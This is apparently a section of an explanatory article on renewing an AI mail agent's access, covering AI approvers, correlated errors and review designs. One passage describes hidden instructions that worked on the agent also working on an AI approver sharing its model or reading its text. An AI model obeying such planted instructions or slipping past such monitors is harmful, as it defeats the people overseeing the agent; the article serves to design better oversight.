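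A model that replaces the human reviewer doesn't get tired. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked 89% of the planted commands at a steady rate. But a model is likely to repeat its mistakes. If it reads the same summary of the mail agent each month, it will probably reach the same conclusion, so 12 approvals will provide little more assurance than one. A model that reviews all 40 of the company's programs may also make the same mistake about every program of the same kind, whereas 40 managers would probably make different mistakes.

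The approver may also share weaknesses with the agent it judges. If both run on the same model, or the approver reads text the agent wrote, hidden instructions that worked on the agent may also work on the approver. The company can reduce this risk by giving the approver records that the agent can't alter, such as the mail server's logs. Using a different model may help too, though two models trained on similar text could still miss the same things.

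A person who reviews the model's approvals may catch fewer of its mistakes than you would expect from her usual record. In Anthropic's test, paid testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

An AI approver also never leaves a request unanswered, so a rule that ends access when nobody answers no longer has any effect. The company can avoid this by letting the model refuse or question a renewal but not grant it. The mail agent's access would still end unless a person approved the renewal, so a mistake by the model could shorten the access but not extend it.

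### Designs and the evidence for them

Several changes to the renewal step could make a refusal more likely. Researchers have tested parts of them, mostly in settings other than renewals.

| Design | How it would work for the mail agent | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A renewer with no stake in the work | Someone in finance decides, instead of the team that relies on the agent | No test found for renewals |
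| A reason written afresh | The form opens empty and doesn't show last year's reason | Specialists' opinions only |
| Evidence of use | The request gives the number of drafts that staff sent in the past month | An interface with more background made reviewers more efficient; no test found with agents |
| Planted bad requests | Some requests are for agents that nobody needs | Anthropic measured refusals this way; no test found of whether planting makes approvers more careful |
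| Two approvers who can't see each other's answer | The office manager and someone in finance answer separately | Mixed results with nurses; no test found for renewals |

A renewer with no stake in the agent has no reason to protect it, but may not know what it does. The nursing trial suggests that such knowledge matters, since independent checks helped only experienced nurses. The company could have the office manager describe what the agent has done and someone outside her team decide whether that justifies another year.

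Entra can require reviewers to give a reason, but it applies the requirement to refusals as well as approvals, so refusing takes as much effort as approving. If the form asked for a reason only for approvals, refusing would be easier than approving. The specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues expected extra effort to produce somewhat more careful decisions, but also longer reviews and annoyed reviewers. Asking about something that has happened since the last renewal, such as a customer's reply to one of the agent's drafts, would also make it harder to paste in an old answer.

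Evidence of use helps only if it shows that somebody benefits from the work, which a count of token renewals doesn't. The company can check the mail server to see how many drafts staff sent, without asking the agent.

The effect of these designs depends on the rule on silence. Suppose two approvers must both say yes, each fails to answer 30% of the time, and silence ends access. An unwanted grant would last less than two years on average, but the company would lose 51% of its wanted grants every year. Entra can send reminders halfway through a review, which should reduce that loss. Its fallback reviewers won't help, because they step in only when a user has no manager or a group has no owner, not when a manager hasn't replied.
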